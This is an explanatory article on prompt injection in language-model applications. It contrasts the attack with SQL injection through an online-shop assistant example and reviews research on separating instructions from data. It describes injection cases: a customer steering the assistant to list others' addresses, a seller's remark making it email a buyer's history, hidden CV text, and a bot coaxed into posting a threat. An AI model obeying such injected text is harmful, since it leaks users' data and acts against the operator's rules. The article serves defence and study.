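# Untrusted User Input in Applications Built on Language Models: Why the Security Risk Is Open-Ended and How It Differs from Classical Application Security

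## What an application does with user input, with and without a language model

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation of it. Companies build these models into customer-support chats, email assistants, coding tools and other applications. Such an application puts text from its users into the model's input and then acts on the output, sometimes by showing it on a page and sometimes by running it as a program. Much of the input comes from people whom the operator, the company running the application, has no reason to trust. Security engineers call this untrusted input, and they dealt with it long before language models existed, because nearly every website takes text from strangers. Following a request through an online shop, once without a model and once with one, shows what the model changes.

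### The order page

Suppose an online shop sells garden tools, some from its own stock and some on behalf of outside sellers. Its order page has a form with one field for an order number and two for a date range. A signed-in customer fills in the form and submits it.

MDN's *Client-server overview*, a guide for web developers, describes the usual steps of a web request. The browser sends the values to the shop's server. The web application, the code that the shop's developers wrote, uses the address to determine which page the customer wants. It reads the values and identifies the customer from a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with the request. Then it fetches the matching records from a database, inserts them into a page template and returns the finished page. It may also do other jobs, such as sending a confirmation email.

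Before the lookup, the application validates the values. An order number must have eight digits and a date must be real; anything else produces an error message. *Injection Flaws*, from the software security foundation OWASP, recommends this check for data from suppliers and partners as well as from the public. The database query is fixed. A developer wrote it in advance to retrieve one customer's orders with a given number between two dates. The customer supplies only the values, and a parameterised query keeps them apart from the command by sending them separately.

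User input can become dangerous when it reaches an interpreter, a component that carries out instructions written as text. The database engine is an interpreter because it executes queries it receives as text, and the customer's browser is one because it runs any script in the page. A sink is a point in a program where data can cause a security-relevant effect. On the order page, the line that sends the query and the line that writes a value into the page are both sinks. There are only a handful of sinks, and a developer can find them by reading the code. Hostile input that reaches one can do damage well beyond the person who typed it. OWASP's list of effects includes damage to back-end databases and the hijacking of other users' sessions, so harm to third parties predates language models.

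### The order assistant

Now the shop adds an assistant that takes any question. A customer asks how much she spent on pruning tools last spring and whether the shop could email her the total. The developers didn't foresee this request and no fixed query answers it, so the application passes it to a language model.

First the application assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. In the opening part, the developers list the columns of the order table and instruct the model to write a short Python program that computes the answer. They also restrict the program to the signed-in customer's orders and permit email only to that customer's address. The application appends the question and sends everything to the model as one text. The developer Simon Willison found it somewhat surprising that software worked by joining strings together this way. In *Prompt injection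 attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) describes his experiments with prompts similar to the order assistant's, which included a database's table layout and had the model turn plain-language questions into queries.

The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. The developers' rules and the customer's question become a single list of numbers, with no firm boundary between them. The model then produces its output one token at a time.

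The model outputs a program of perhaps ten lines that loads the order table, keeps the rows with the right customer and dates, and adds up the prices. This is generated code, meaning code that the model writes while the application is running and that the application then executes. The Python runtime is the interpreter here, with much the same job as the database engine on the order page. Unlike the query on that page, which a developer wrote in advance, the text of this program depends partly on the customer's wording.

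The application then puts the program's result into another prompt so that the model can write a reply. The order table has a remarks column where outside sellers note things like late dispatches. Whenever a program prints these remarks, they become part of that prompt.

For the email, the model produces a tool call, which is output that the application carries out as an action. This call contains the name of an email function, an address and a message. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the model passes data to the application, and the application's own code fetches information or takes the action. Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* teaches a version in which the application also validates the request before executing it. In both versions, the application sends the email from the shop's account. This shop's email function accepts any address.

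A component's authority is everything it may read, change or send. The assistant has the shop's authority. Its programs run on the shop's server and use a database account that can read every row of the order table, because the assistant has to serve every customer. The order page uses the same account, but code that no customer can alter restricts the page to one customer's orders, whereas the assistant's restriction is a sentence in the prompt.

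### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Suppose a customer types text designed to make the model ignore that restriction and write a program that lists the names and addresses of everyone who ordered last month. If the model complies, this is prompt injection, in which untrusted text in a prompt makes the model depart from the instructions of the application or its user.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and has more than one source. The company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, on 3 May 2022 and published its account that September as *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). On 13 May, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, used the phrase "prompt-injection attack" when asking whether services built around GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, an attack in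 which a user's text becomes part of a database command. Willison proposed the same name on 12 September, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation redirected the model. Willison (2025) credits @himbodhisattva with coining the term.

The customer who wants the address list attacks directly, by typing the text herself. In indirect injection, the text arrives in something the application reads. For example, one of the outside sellers could put a remark on an order asking the model to email the buyer's order history to the seller. When the buyer asks about a late parcel, the program prints the remark, which enters the next prompt, and the assistant emails the history to the seller. The buyer has done nothing unusual and may never see the remark.

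Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had until then mostly attacked their own sessions with a model. They described attacks delivered through web pages that a search chatbot retrieves, emails that an assistant processes, and text that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into a chat, so the person typing isn't always the attacker. In their tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the browser, instructions invisible to the human reader still affected the model. David C gives a more everyday example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it.

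Retrieved text can change a chatbot's behavior even when there is no attacker. In *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, Willison (2025) describes how someone's chatbot began answering as a gerbil because it had retrieved a passage from Willison's software documentation that included a sample command for making a model play one.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, put the definition into symbols. They write the model's input as

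C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt (the developers' instructions), u is the user's message and d is the set of data segments, such as retrieved documents and the outputs of tools. The model is supposed to follow s and u and to treat d purely as content. An attacker writes a text x and places it in u, which makes the injection direct, or in one of the segments of d, which makes it indirect. The attack succeeds when the model treats x as an instruction of high authority and its response violates the rules in s or the original intent of u. The customer after the address list puts x in u and breaks s. The seller's remark sits in d, and the resulting email breaks the shop's rules and betrays the buyer's intent as well.

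The two attackers also differ in their authority to instruct the assistant. Damianakis and Psounis summarise how several companies' documents rank the texts in a model's prompt, but caution that their summary is not an agreed standard. Developers' instructions rank high and the user's message ranks in the middle. Retrieved documents, tool outputs and text quoted inside a user's message have no authority. A customer may therefore tell the assistant to do some things, but she exceeds that permission when she asks for other people's addresses. The seller has no authority to give the assistant any instructions.

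Jailbreaking is an attack on the model's safety training. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak makes the model answer anyway. A customer who uses the order assistant to get instructions for building a bomb is jailbreaking it, and the attack doesn't involve the order table. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Damianakis and Psounis similarly require that a prompt injection override an instruction from the application or its user.

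Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. The customer asking about bombs probably also breaks the shop's rule that the assistant should stick to orders, which would make her request both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. A customer who gets the assistant to recommend a rival shop has only carried out a prompt injection. Usage also varies. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that both OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection.

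Willison insists on distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection because they cause different kinds of damage. He wrote in 2024 that a jailbreak usually leads to an embarrassing screenshot, and that the theoretical worst case is real help with a crime. That worst case looks less theoretical with the models of late 2026. The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the application can do.

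### Who attacks and who is harmed

In the order assistant, the same weakness can hurt quite different people.

| Who is harmed | Who writes the text | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Only the customer who typed it | That customer | Gives a silly answer or a wrong total for the customer's own orders |
| The operator | A customer | Runs a program that never finishes and ties up the shop's server |
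| Other customers | A customer | Lists their names and addresses |
| The customer asking a question | An outside seller | Emails that customer's order history to the seller |
| Outsiders | A customer or a seller | Sends fraudulent emails to strangers from the shop's address |

An attack does little harm if it affects only the customer who makes it. In Willison's example, a user persuades a translation app to talk like a pirate, but she gains no information or power she lacked before. Other attacks affect the application's owner. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer mentions of remote work, and users soon got it to post a threat against the president. They reached no private data, but the threat appeared publicly under the startup's name. Even fewer attacks are harmless when the application runs generated code, because the code runs on the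 shop's computer and can use up capacity that other customers need.

An injection is serious when it lets the attacker act through the operator's credentials, and so do things that the application is allowed to do but the attacker is not. The customer has no login to the order database, but the assistant does, and she can try to steer how the assistant uses it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a component that is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe an earlier study of a chatbot whose database account could read all tables and run any type of command. An outside web user with no direct access to the database could get at its contents using only plain-language requests to the chatbot.

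David C measures the possible impact as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the application's tools. By that measure, launching the order assistant is comparable to giving every customer, and every seller who can write a remark, a login to the order database and use of the shop's email account.

The shop could reduce the risk by letting each program read only the signed-in customer's rows. A customer trying to get other people's addresses would then find only her own orders. The seller's remark would still work, because the seller wants the buyer's own rows, which the program can still read.

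## Classical injection attacks and why they can be closed off

Unlike the order page's developers, the developers of many early web applications pasted users' values straight into the text of queries written in SQL, the language most databases use for queries. This made SQL injection possible, an attack that now has a reliable fix. Defining the attack exactly helps explain why the fix works and what a similar fix would require elsewhere.

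### Injection as a change of structure

Suppose the shop's developers had carelessly built the order page so that it doesn't check that an order number has eight digits, and it assembles the query by joining strings. The developers wrote the query to select every order where the customer number is the signed-in customer's and the order number is whatever she typed.

Su and Wassermann gave the first formal definition of command injection attacks in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006). They treat a web application as a function P that takes inputs i₁, …, iₙ and returns a query q. The query is a sequence of strings joined together, each either a constant the developer wrote or an input that has passed through a filter f, which might remove or replace certain characters. The database receives only the finished query, with no record of which characters came from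 the developer and which came from the user.

Before running a query, the database parses it into a tree that represents its grammatical structure. The leaves of this parse tree are the query's words, numbers and symbols, and each node above them groups some leaves into a unit, such as a number, a comparison or a whole condition.

When the customer types an ordinary order number, the condition's top node is an AND. Its left branch compares the customer number with hers, and its right branch compares the order number with the digits she typed. Those digits are the only thing under a node labelled "number".

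Now she types an order number, then the word OR, then a comparison that is always true, such as 1 = 1. SQL groups AND before OR, much as arithmetic groups multiplication before addition, so the top node of the tree is now an OR. The developers' whole condition, still joined by AND, is on its left, and the always-true comparison is on its right. A row needs to satisfy only one side, so every row qualifies and the page shows everyone's orders. The customer's text is also scattered over the tree, with the digits at the bottom left, the OR at the top and the comparison on the right. No node covers exactly her text, because the smallest node that covers all of it also covers the developers' condition.

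Su and Wassermann build their definition on this difference. The developer first chooses a set U of permitted units, for example numbers and strings. An input has a valid syntactic form if some node of a permitted kind has exactly that input as its leaves. A query q is an injection attack if

- q has a valid parse tree, and
- at least one filtered input fₖ(iₖ) in q does not have a valid syntactic form in that tree.

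The first condition leaves out garbled queries, which the database would reject anyway.

The definition also explains why some older defences fail. In Su and Wassermann's example, an online store looks up a customer's saved credit cards by name and card type. The store's code doubles every apostrophe so that nobody can end a quoted string early and add commands after it. But the card type is a number with no quotation marks around it, so an attacker doesn't need an apostrophe to inject commands there. Banning apostrophes would leave the same gap and also reject names such as O'Brian.

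Su and Wassermann turned the definition into a program, SQLCHECK, which sits between the application and the database. The application puts markers before and after each input, which stay with the text in the query. SQLCHECK parses the query with a modified SQL grammar, in which a pair of markers may enclose only one complete permitted unit. If the query parses, SQLCHECK removes the markers and sends the query to the database. Otherwise, it blocks the query.

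They prove that this procedure is "sound and complete", meaning that for every possible input, it lets a query through if and only if the query is grammatical SQL and isn't an attack under their definition. Unlike a list of known attacks, the proof covers inputs nobody has thought of yet.

The proof rests on several assumptions. The developers' own text must express what they want, so a query that deletes a needed table by mistake doesn't count as an attack. The attacker can't have taken over the application through some other flaw. The filters must leave the markers intact, and the attacker mustn't be able to guess them. The published version used random four-letter strings as markers, and Su and Wassermann concede that an attacker could find them by trying every combination. Finally, the developers must have marked every input and checked every query, and the proof doesn't address whether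 they have.

In tests on five web applications, each written in two programming languages, SQLCHECK blocked all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests. It took about three milliseconds per query. Another research group had compiled the inputs from public advisories and similar sources, and nobody had written them specifically to defeat SQLCHECK. The tests are good evidence that the program works as intended, but the argument that it will also stop new attacks depends on the proof.

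### Injection as code outside a finished value

The proof covers only attacks as Su and Wassermann define them. In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti argue that this definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless input.

SQLCHECK can miss an attack. Suppose the customer types a call to a function that shuts down the database. A function call is a complete grammatical unit, so the parse tree has a node with exactly her text beneath it. If the developer's policy permits function calls, SQLCHECK lets the query through. Su and Wassermann had written that even under the loosest policy, an attacker whose input went into a comparison could at most change how many rows came back. The function call is a realistic counterexample, because every major SQL database that Ray and Ligatti knew of let queries call functions.

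The false alarms come from inputs that fill only part of a unit. Suppose the shop's customers search by product code, entering the prefix in one box and the number in another, and the application joins the two with a hyphen inside quotation marks. The tree has one node for the whole quoted string, and neither input fills it. Under Su and Wassermann's definition this is an attack, although the customer supplied only plain text. Ray and Ligatti's version of the example uses a file name and its extension.

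A stricter policy, such as permitting only numbers and strings, would help with the function call. Su and Wassermann allow a different policy for each combination of field and query, but Ray and Ligatti reply that it's unclear how a developer would know which units to permit. No choice of permitted units would solve the problem with the product code.

Their replacement depends on what the database does with the input. A value is a finished result, such as a number, a quoted string or TRUE, which leaves the database nothing to compute. It is closed if it contains no variable that the database still has to look up. Any symbol that isn't part of a closed value is code, including operators, function calls and column names. For a query p made of the symbols σ₁, …, σₙ, this gives two conditions:

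Code(p, i) holds if no closed value in p contains the symbol σᵢ.

An attack occurs exactly when, for some i, σᵢ is tainted and Code(p, i) holds.

A symbol is "tainted" if the application copied it from an untrusted source. The ordinary order number is harmless because all its digits belong to a closed value. The always-true condition is an attack because, although its numbers are values, the OR and the equals sign are code. The function call is code throughout. Both halves of the product code are harmless because they lie inside one quoted string. Whether a symbol is code also depends on context. For example, the number 40 is a value in a comparison but code in a command that creates a column 40 characters wide.

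Ray and Ligatti deliberately leave the developer's intent out of their definition. phpMyAdmin, a web tool for managing databases, is designed to take SQL from its users, but the definition counts each such use as an injection. Some harmful input doesn't count, such as a value of the wrong type that makes a query fail but isn't code. The definition also covers only text that the application copies, so it wouldn't apply to an application that capitalises its input first. Ray and Ligatti therefore offer a broader version that treats everything computed from untrusted input as tainted. That version would cover the order assistant's generated code, which depends on the customer's question but doesn't necessarily copy any of it. But it also flags harmless programs, such as a course website that calculates a student's discussion group from her student number.

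Under the narrower definition, any application that always copies some untrusted input into its query without inspecting it is open to injection, a result that surprised Ray and Ligatti. They prove this for a simplified form of SQL by constructing a successful attack for each kind of value. A monitor could in principle catch exactly these attacks by following every character through the running program. It's much easier to stop copying input into queries, because tracking at that level of detail had added many thousands of percent to running times in earlier work.

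### How a parameterised query works

A parameterised query never puts the input into the text of the command. On the order page, it works in four steps:

1. The application sends the database the developers' query, with a placeholder where the order number belongs.
2. The database parses this text and builds the tree, reserving one leaf for a value. The structure is now fixed, and the database hasn't yet received anything the customer typed.
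3. The application sends the customer's text separately, as the value for the placeholder.
4. The database puts the value at the reserved leaf and runs the query. It doesn't parse the value as SQL.

If the customer types the always-true condition, the database treats all of it, including the OR, as the value of the order number. It then either finds no matching order or reports that the text isn't a number. Nobody has to recognise the input as an attack, and the same steps protect against every other input. The query passes both definitions by construction, because the input always fills exactly one node and is a closed value.

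*Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US agencies CISA and the FBI, recommends parameterised queries over sanitising input, which means removing or altering dangerous characters. According to the alert, sanitising may stop some attacks, but it is brittle and attackers can often get around it. The agencies also want software makers to build parameterised queries into their development libraries, so that programmers get them by default.

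The protection must also cover text already in the database. An outside seller's remark may enter the order table safely through a parameterised query, but another page may paste it into a new query months later. Security engineers call this a second-order attack. The shop prevents it by parameterising the later query as well.

A placeholder can hold only a value, so it doesn't help when users are supposed to supply part of the command. The bug tracker Bugzilla, for example, lets users save and reuse search conditions. Su and Wassermann point out that such applications need a check that permits larger pieces of SQL, and their grammar-based method can provide one.

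### Buffer overflows and non-executable memory

David C places SQL injection in a wider family of flaws in which a system runs data as instructions. The buffer overflow is another. Programs in languages such as C reserve a block of memory, or buffer, for incoming text. If the program doesn't check the text's length, a long input runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory after it. That memory may include the return address, which determines where the processor continues when the current function ends. In the classic attack, the input contains machine instructions and a new return address that points to them, so the processor runs the attacker's data as a program.

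Non-executable memory blocks that last step. The operating system marks regions of memory that hold the program's own instructions as executable and regions that hold input as non-executable. When the processor jumps to the attacker's instructions, the hardware detects that the region isn't executable and the operating system stops the program. As with a parameterised query, the protection doesn't depend on what the input contains.

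The protection is less complete, though, because the overflow still happens and an attacker can point the return address at instructions already in the program. Preventing this takes further measures, such as programming languages that check lengths automatically. David C's example of a fix is memory tagging in Arm processors, which is a different hardware defence.

### What these fixes depend on

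Both defenses rely on a fixed rule for telling instructions from data. SQL's grammar determines whether a piece of text stands where a value belongs, and a memory region's permissions determine whether the processor can run its contents.

The interpreter also has to be deterministic, meaning that it treats the same input the same way every time. Because the database always follows the grammar, a proof about parse trees is also a proof about what the database will do. If the database sometimes executed a value as a command, separating values from commands beforehand would not reliably prevent injection.

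Developers also need to know where input enters. In the largest application that Su and Wassermann tested, an online bookstore with more than 9,000 lines of code, input entered at 121 places and the program built queries at 56. Because much of this went through shared functions, nine pairs of markers and 18 checks were enough, and a developer can add that many by hand. A prompt has no comparable grammar, which is one reason David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix.

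### How common SQL injection still is

Even with such favourable conditions, the fix spread slowly. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s. In 2004, MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements, the mechanism behind parameterised queries. CISA and the FBI note that SQL injection was considered an "unforgivable" flaw by 2007. David C writes that the attacks peaked around 2010, that a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and that SQL injection is now rare in websites.

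SQL injection still does serious damage. CISA and the FBI issued their alert after attackers used it against a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. In August 2026 CISA added a flaw in Metabase, a data-analysis tool, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw let attackers gain administrator access without logging in, according to SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

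Two well-known rankings, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), give rather different impressions of how common it is. Both also include cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a script in another person's browser.

| Flaw | OWASP, 2025 | MITRE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Part of Injection, 5th (3rd in 2021) | 2nd (3rd in 2024) |
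| Cross-site scripting | Part of Injection | 1st (1st in 2024) |
| Missing or broken access control | 1st (1st in 2021) | Missing Authorization, 4th (9th in 2024) |
| Buffer overflow | No category of its own | 11th, 14th and 16th, as three separate types |

The difference comes partly from what each organisation counts. OWASP counts how many of more than 2.8 million tested applications had a given weakness at least once. It describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact. MITRE's list draws on 39,080 published vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). SQL injection can therefore be found in few applications and still account for many of the flaws researchers publish in a year.

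Changes in rank are weaker evidence than they appear. OWASP merged cross-site scripting into Injection in 2021, so the category's current rank isn't directly comparable with its ranks before then (NVISO, *OWASP Top 10 2025*, 2026). MITRE (2025) changed how it assigns vulnerabilities to weakness types for its 2025 list, which may explain some of the changes in rank on that list.

Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue belong to types, injection and others, that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA attributes the persistence of the most avoidable types to software companies' culture and slow adoption of secure design rather than to technical difficulty. That seems right for SQL injection, at least, since developers have had the fix for over twenty years.

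### Classical flaws with no such fix

Broken access control, first on OWASP's list, is harder to close off. Suppose the shop's developers use a parameterised query but forget the condition on the customer number, and a customer types a stranger's order number. The input has the expected eight digits and the query treats it only as a value, so the database runs the query correctly and returns the stranger's order.

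The same protections don't stop errors in business logic. For example, the shop might accept an order for minus two spades and credit the customer with the price. Every value in that order is well formed, and none of the input has become code.

Whether a customer may see an order or buy a negative number of spades depends on the shop's own rules, which the SQL grammar doesn't cover. Libraries can make access checks easier to write, but developers still have to decide the rules and make sure every page follows them.

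## Why a prompt has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Once the order page uses a parameterised query, its developers can stop worrying that something a customer types will change the query. The order assistant's developers would like the same assurance about customers' questions and sellers' remarks. David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages people to expect a similar fix, as many security professionals from a web application background apparently do.

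### The argument against the SQL comparison

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- All the text in a prompt reaches the model as one sequence of tokens.
- Any token in the sequence can influence the next token the model produces.
- No parser marks which tokens may give commands.
- Therefore prompts have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

David C words the conclusion cautiously: prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

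Many applications now send a model a list of messages instead of one plain string. Each message has a role, such as system, user or tool, and the provider's software puts special tokens, or tags, around it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, object that an attacker can type the tags, but a careful provider can prevent that. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, write that software now inserts the tags and users don't control them. Even so, a tag that nobody can forge is still a token in the same sequence, and the model has to learn from examples what it means. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, told a security conference that models have no reliable mechanism for enforcing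 different privileges within the sequence.

The claim about influence follows from how these models compute. A model consists of layers, and in each layer it calculates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. It does this by mixing in information from earlier tokens, a step known as attention. Pant and colleagues split the sum into two parts:

new state at c = Σ (j in T) αⱼ W hⱼ + Σ (j in U) αⱼ W hⱼ

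Here c is the position where the model is about to write, T is the set of trusted positions, and U is the set of untrusted ones. The hidden state at position j in the layer below is hⱼ, W is a matrix learned in training, and αⱼ is the weight that c gives to position j. If all the weights in the right-hand sum were zero, the order assistant couldn't take the customer's question into account. So untrusted text influences the output of any useful model. That isn't alarming in itself, since an order number also influences what a database returns, but the database confines this influence to one leaf of a parse tree.

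Experiments can test whether anything in a model does the parser's job. Ye and colleagues wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden states which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical across tags, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags. The researchers then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, as if the messages had come from a web page. In four open models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. If its output had depended only on the tags, it should have identified nearly all of the text as tool output. The models' hidden states therefore represented text that sounded like a user's as user text, even inside tool tags.

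This confusion was associated with successful attacks. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out a private file. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command registered least like user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most like it. They also found that the later text comes in a prompt, the less it registers as system text, and that extra system tags make no difference. If that holds for the order assistant's model, a rule the developers add at the end of a long set of instructions may carry less weight than one at the start. The four models tested were of moderate size, and larger ones may behave differently.

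Models do learn some distinction between instructions and data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained similar classifiers on ordinary models and found that they could reliably separate the two using the hidden states after several layers of processing. David C's statement that a model makes no distinction "under the hood" is therefore right about the model's design but too strong about what it learns in training. Unlike SQL's grammar, though, the learned distinction has exceptions, and an attacker can look for wording it doesn't cover.

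This conclusion applies to models as companies build them today, but not necessarily to other designs. The order assistant also poses a problem that the order page did not, because the customer's question is supposed to instruct the model. A placeholder that stopped the model from following instructions in a text would suit the seller's remark, but using one for the customer's question would make the assistant useless.

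### How to measure separation

Researchers call the missing property instruction-data separation: a model has it if it never carries out text supplied as data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave it a formal measure. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, whose output is a probability distribution over possible replies. They take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task. They place the probe once in the data and once in the instructions and compare the results:

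sep(g) = E [ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that just joined its two inputs would receive the same text both times, so its score would be zero. The score would be high for a model that carried out the probe only when it appeared among the instructions, because its behavior would differ greatly between the two cases.

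Nobody can compute this exactly, because a model has far too many possible replies. The practical version relies on a witness, a word that almost certainly appears in the reply if the model carries out the probe and almost certainly doesn't otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge whether a paragraph about a product launch is positive or negative. The probe, added to the paragraph, asks for the name for a group of crows, and the witness is "murder". Over a whole dataset, the score becomes

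separation = (items where the witness appears with the probe in the instructions but not with the probe in the data) ÷ (items where the witness appears with the probe in the instructions)

A second metric, utility, is the share of all items where the witness appears when the probe is in the instructions. It measures whether the model can follow instructions at all.

The researchers built a dataset called SEP, with 9,160 items and 100 handwritten probes, and tested nine models of the time. They put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. The table gives some of their results, with utility in brackets.

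| Model | No special measures | Best prompt found | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% (83.3%) | 95.3% (96.6%) | Not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% (36.7%) | 92.4% (15.3%) | 95.0% (30.1%) |
| Gemma 7B | 56.9% (46.7%) | 56.9% (46.7%) | 96.4% (64.7%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% (86.0%) | 49.8% (74.0%) | 98.4% (51.6%) |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% (84.8%) | 30.8% (86.2%) | 97.0% (69.2%) |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% (67.8%) | 52.6% (62.3%) | 95.5% (50.0%) |

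Without special measures, GPT-4 answered about four in five of the probes that it should have treated as data. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers suspect that small models struggle to do two things at once and so neglect the probe, while large ones complete both tasks. They concluded that bigger models and more training data probably wouldn't solve the problem. The results without special measures are not quite a fair test, however, because developers had trained the models to respond to user messages, which here stood in for pure data.

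*SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models against injection, still uses SEP and tests each item with six fixed attack variants that differ in the form and position of the injected text. A high separation score can mislead, because a model that refuses every request never answers a probe and so appears to separate instructions from data perfectly. The test therefore also needs a measure like utility.

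A model can also avoid carrying out a probe by ignoring it. Suppose a seller's remark reads "Ring the bell twice when collecting" and the customer asks the assistant to translate it. If the model leaves the sentence out, it hasn't followed the seller's instruction, but the customer doesn't get the information she asked for. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes between carrying out injected text, processing it as data and ignoring it. Older tests don't separate the last two. Most probes are also harmless questions in fixed wording, while an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it works.

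### Marking data, ranking sources and training

The simplest way to create a boundary is to tell the model where it is. Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft researchers, marks the untrusted part of a prompt, for instance with special tokens around it. David C reports that such marking makes injection harder and that even putting outside text between XML tags can help. The "best prompt" column in the table comes from a similar technique, in which researchers tried several templates on each model and kept the one that best separated instructions from data. GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, but Gemma 7B's didn't change. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to generate much of the dataset. Even with the best template, GPT-4 answered hundreds of probes it had explicit instructions not to answer.

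Other developers train models to respect the ranking of sources, with the shop's rules first, the customer's question second and the seller's remark last. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports about a fivefold gain on SEP from such training. Refusals don't explain the gain, because the models kept responding properly to over 94% of prompts. But they still carried out between 11.8% and 13.9% of the probes in the data.

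Developers can also keep the ranking in ordinary software outside the model. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes software that labels every part of a prompt with its source and blocks parts that try to overrule a higher-ranking one. The labels are completely reliable, but the software detects attempts to overrule by looking for particular phrases, so in practice it is an input filter with a filter's weaknesses. In a test, it caught all 100 attacks and let through all 50 legitimate requests, but Alam and colleagues don't regard this result as a guarantee.

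StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved tokens and trains the model to ignore any instructions that appear in the data. SecAlign uses preference optimisation. It trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the reply that sticks to the task more likely and the reply that obeys the injected text less likely. Meta SecAlign applies this approach to Meta's Llama models.

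As the table's "fine-tuning" column shows, preference training raised the average separation of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. A shop would notice its assistant failing more often at legitimate tasks. Reserved tokens without such training seem to achieve much less. The comparison models in *ASIDE* had tokens of the kind StruQ uses and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data, but their training contained no attacks. Injections from a test set based on StruQ succeeded against them 45.6% of the time on average.

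A model trained against attacks may have learned to recognise where text comes from, which would protect it against new attacks too, or it may have learned what attacks usually look like. Ye and colleagues conclude from their classifiers that current models mostly do the latter. They cite earlier work in which human attackers routinely succeeded against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

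### Separate embeddings

ASIDE, the method that gives the paper its name, goes further by changing the model's first step. An ordinary model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, so the word "email" has the same embedding in the shop's rules as in a seller's remark. In ASIDE, the application tells the model which tokens are data, and the model rotates their embeddings by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). Instructions keep their normal embeddings. A seller can't type anything that undoes the rotation, because the application chooses which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from.

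The researchers then gave the altered models ordinary training, without any examples of attacks, so that any improvement would come from the new design. Compared with the models that used reserved tokens, separation scores rose by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, with little change in utility for most models. Average attack success also fell on every test of indirect injection:

| Test of indirect injection | Reserved tokens | ASIDE |
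|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of the familiar kind | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of other kinds | 45% | 36% |

Results varied widely around the averages. On the StruQ test with familiar attacks, the attack success rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. Direct injection was harder to reduce. Its success rate fell by about nine percentage points on two tests, by less than three on a third, and not at all on the fourth.

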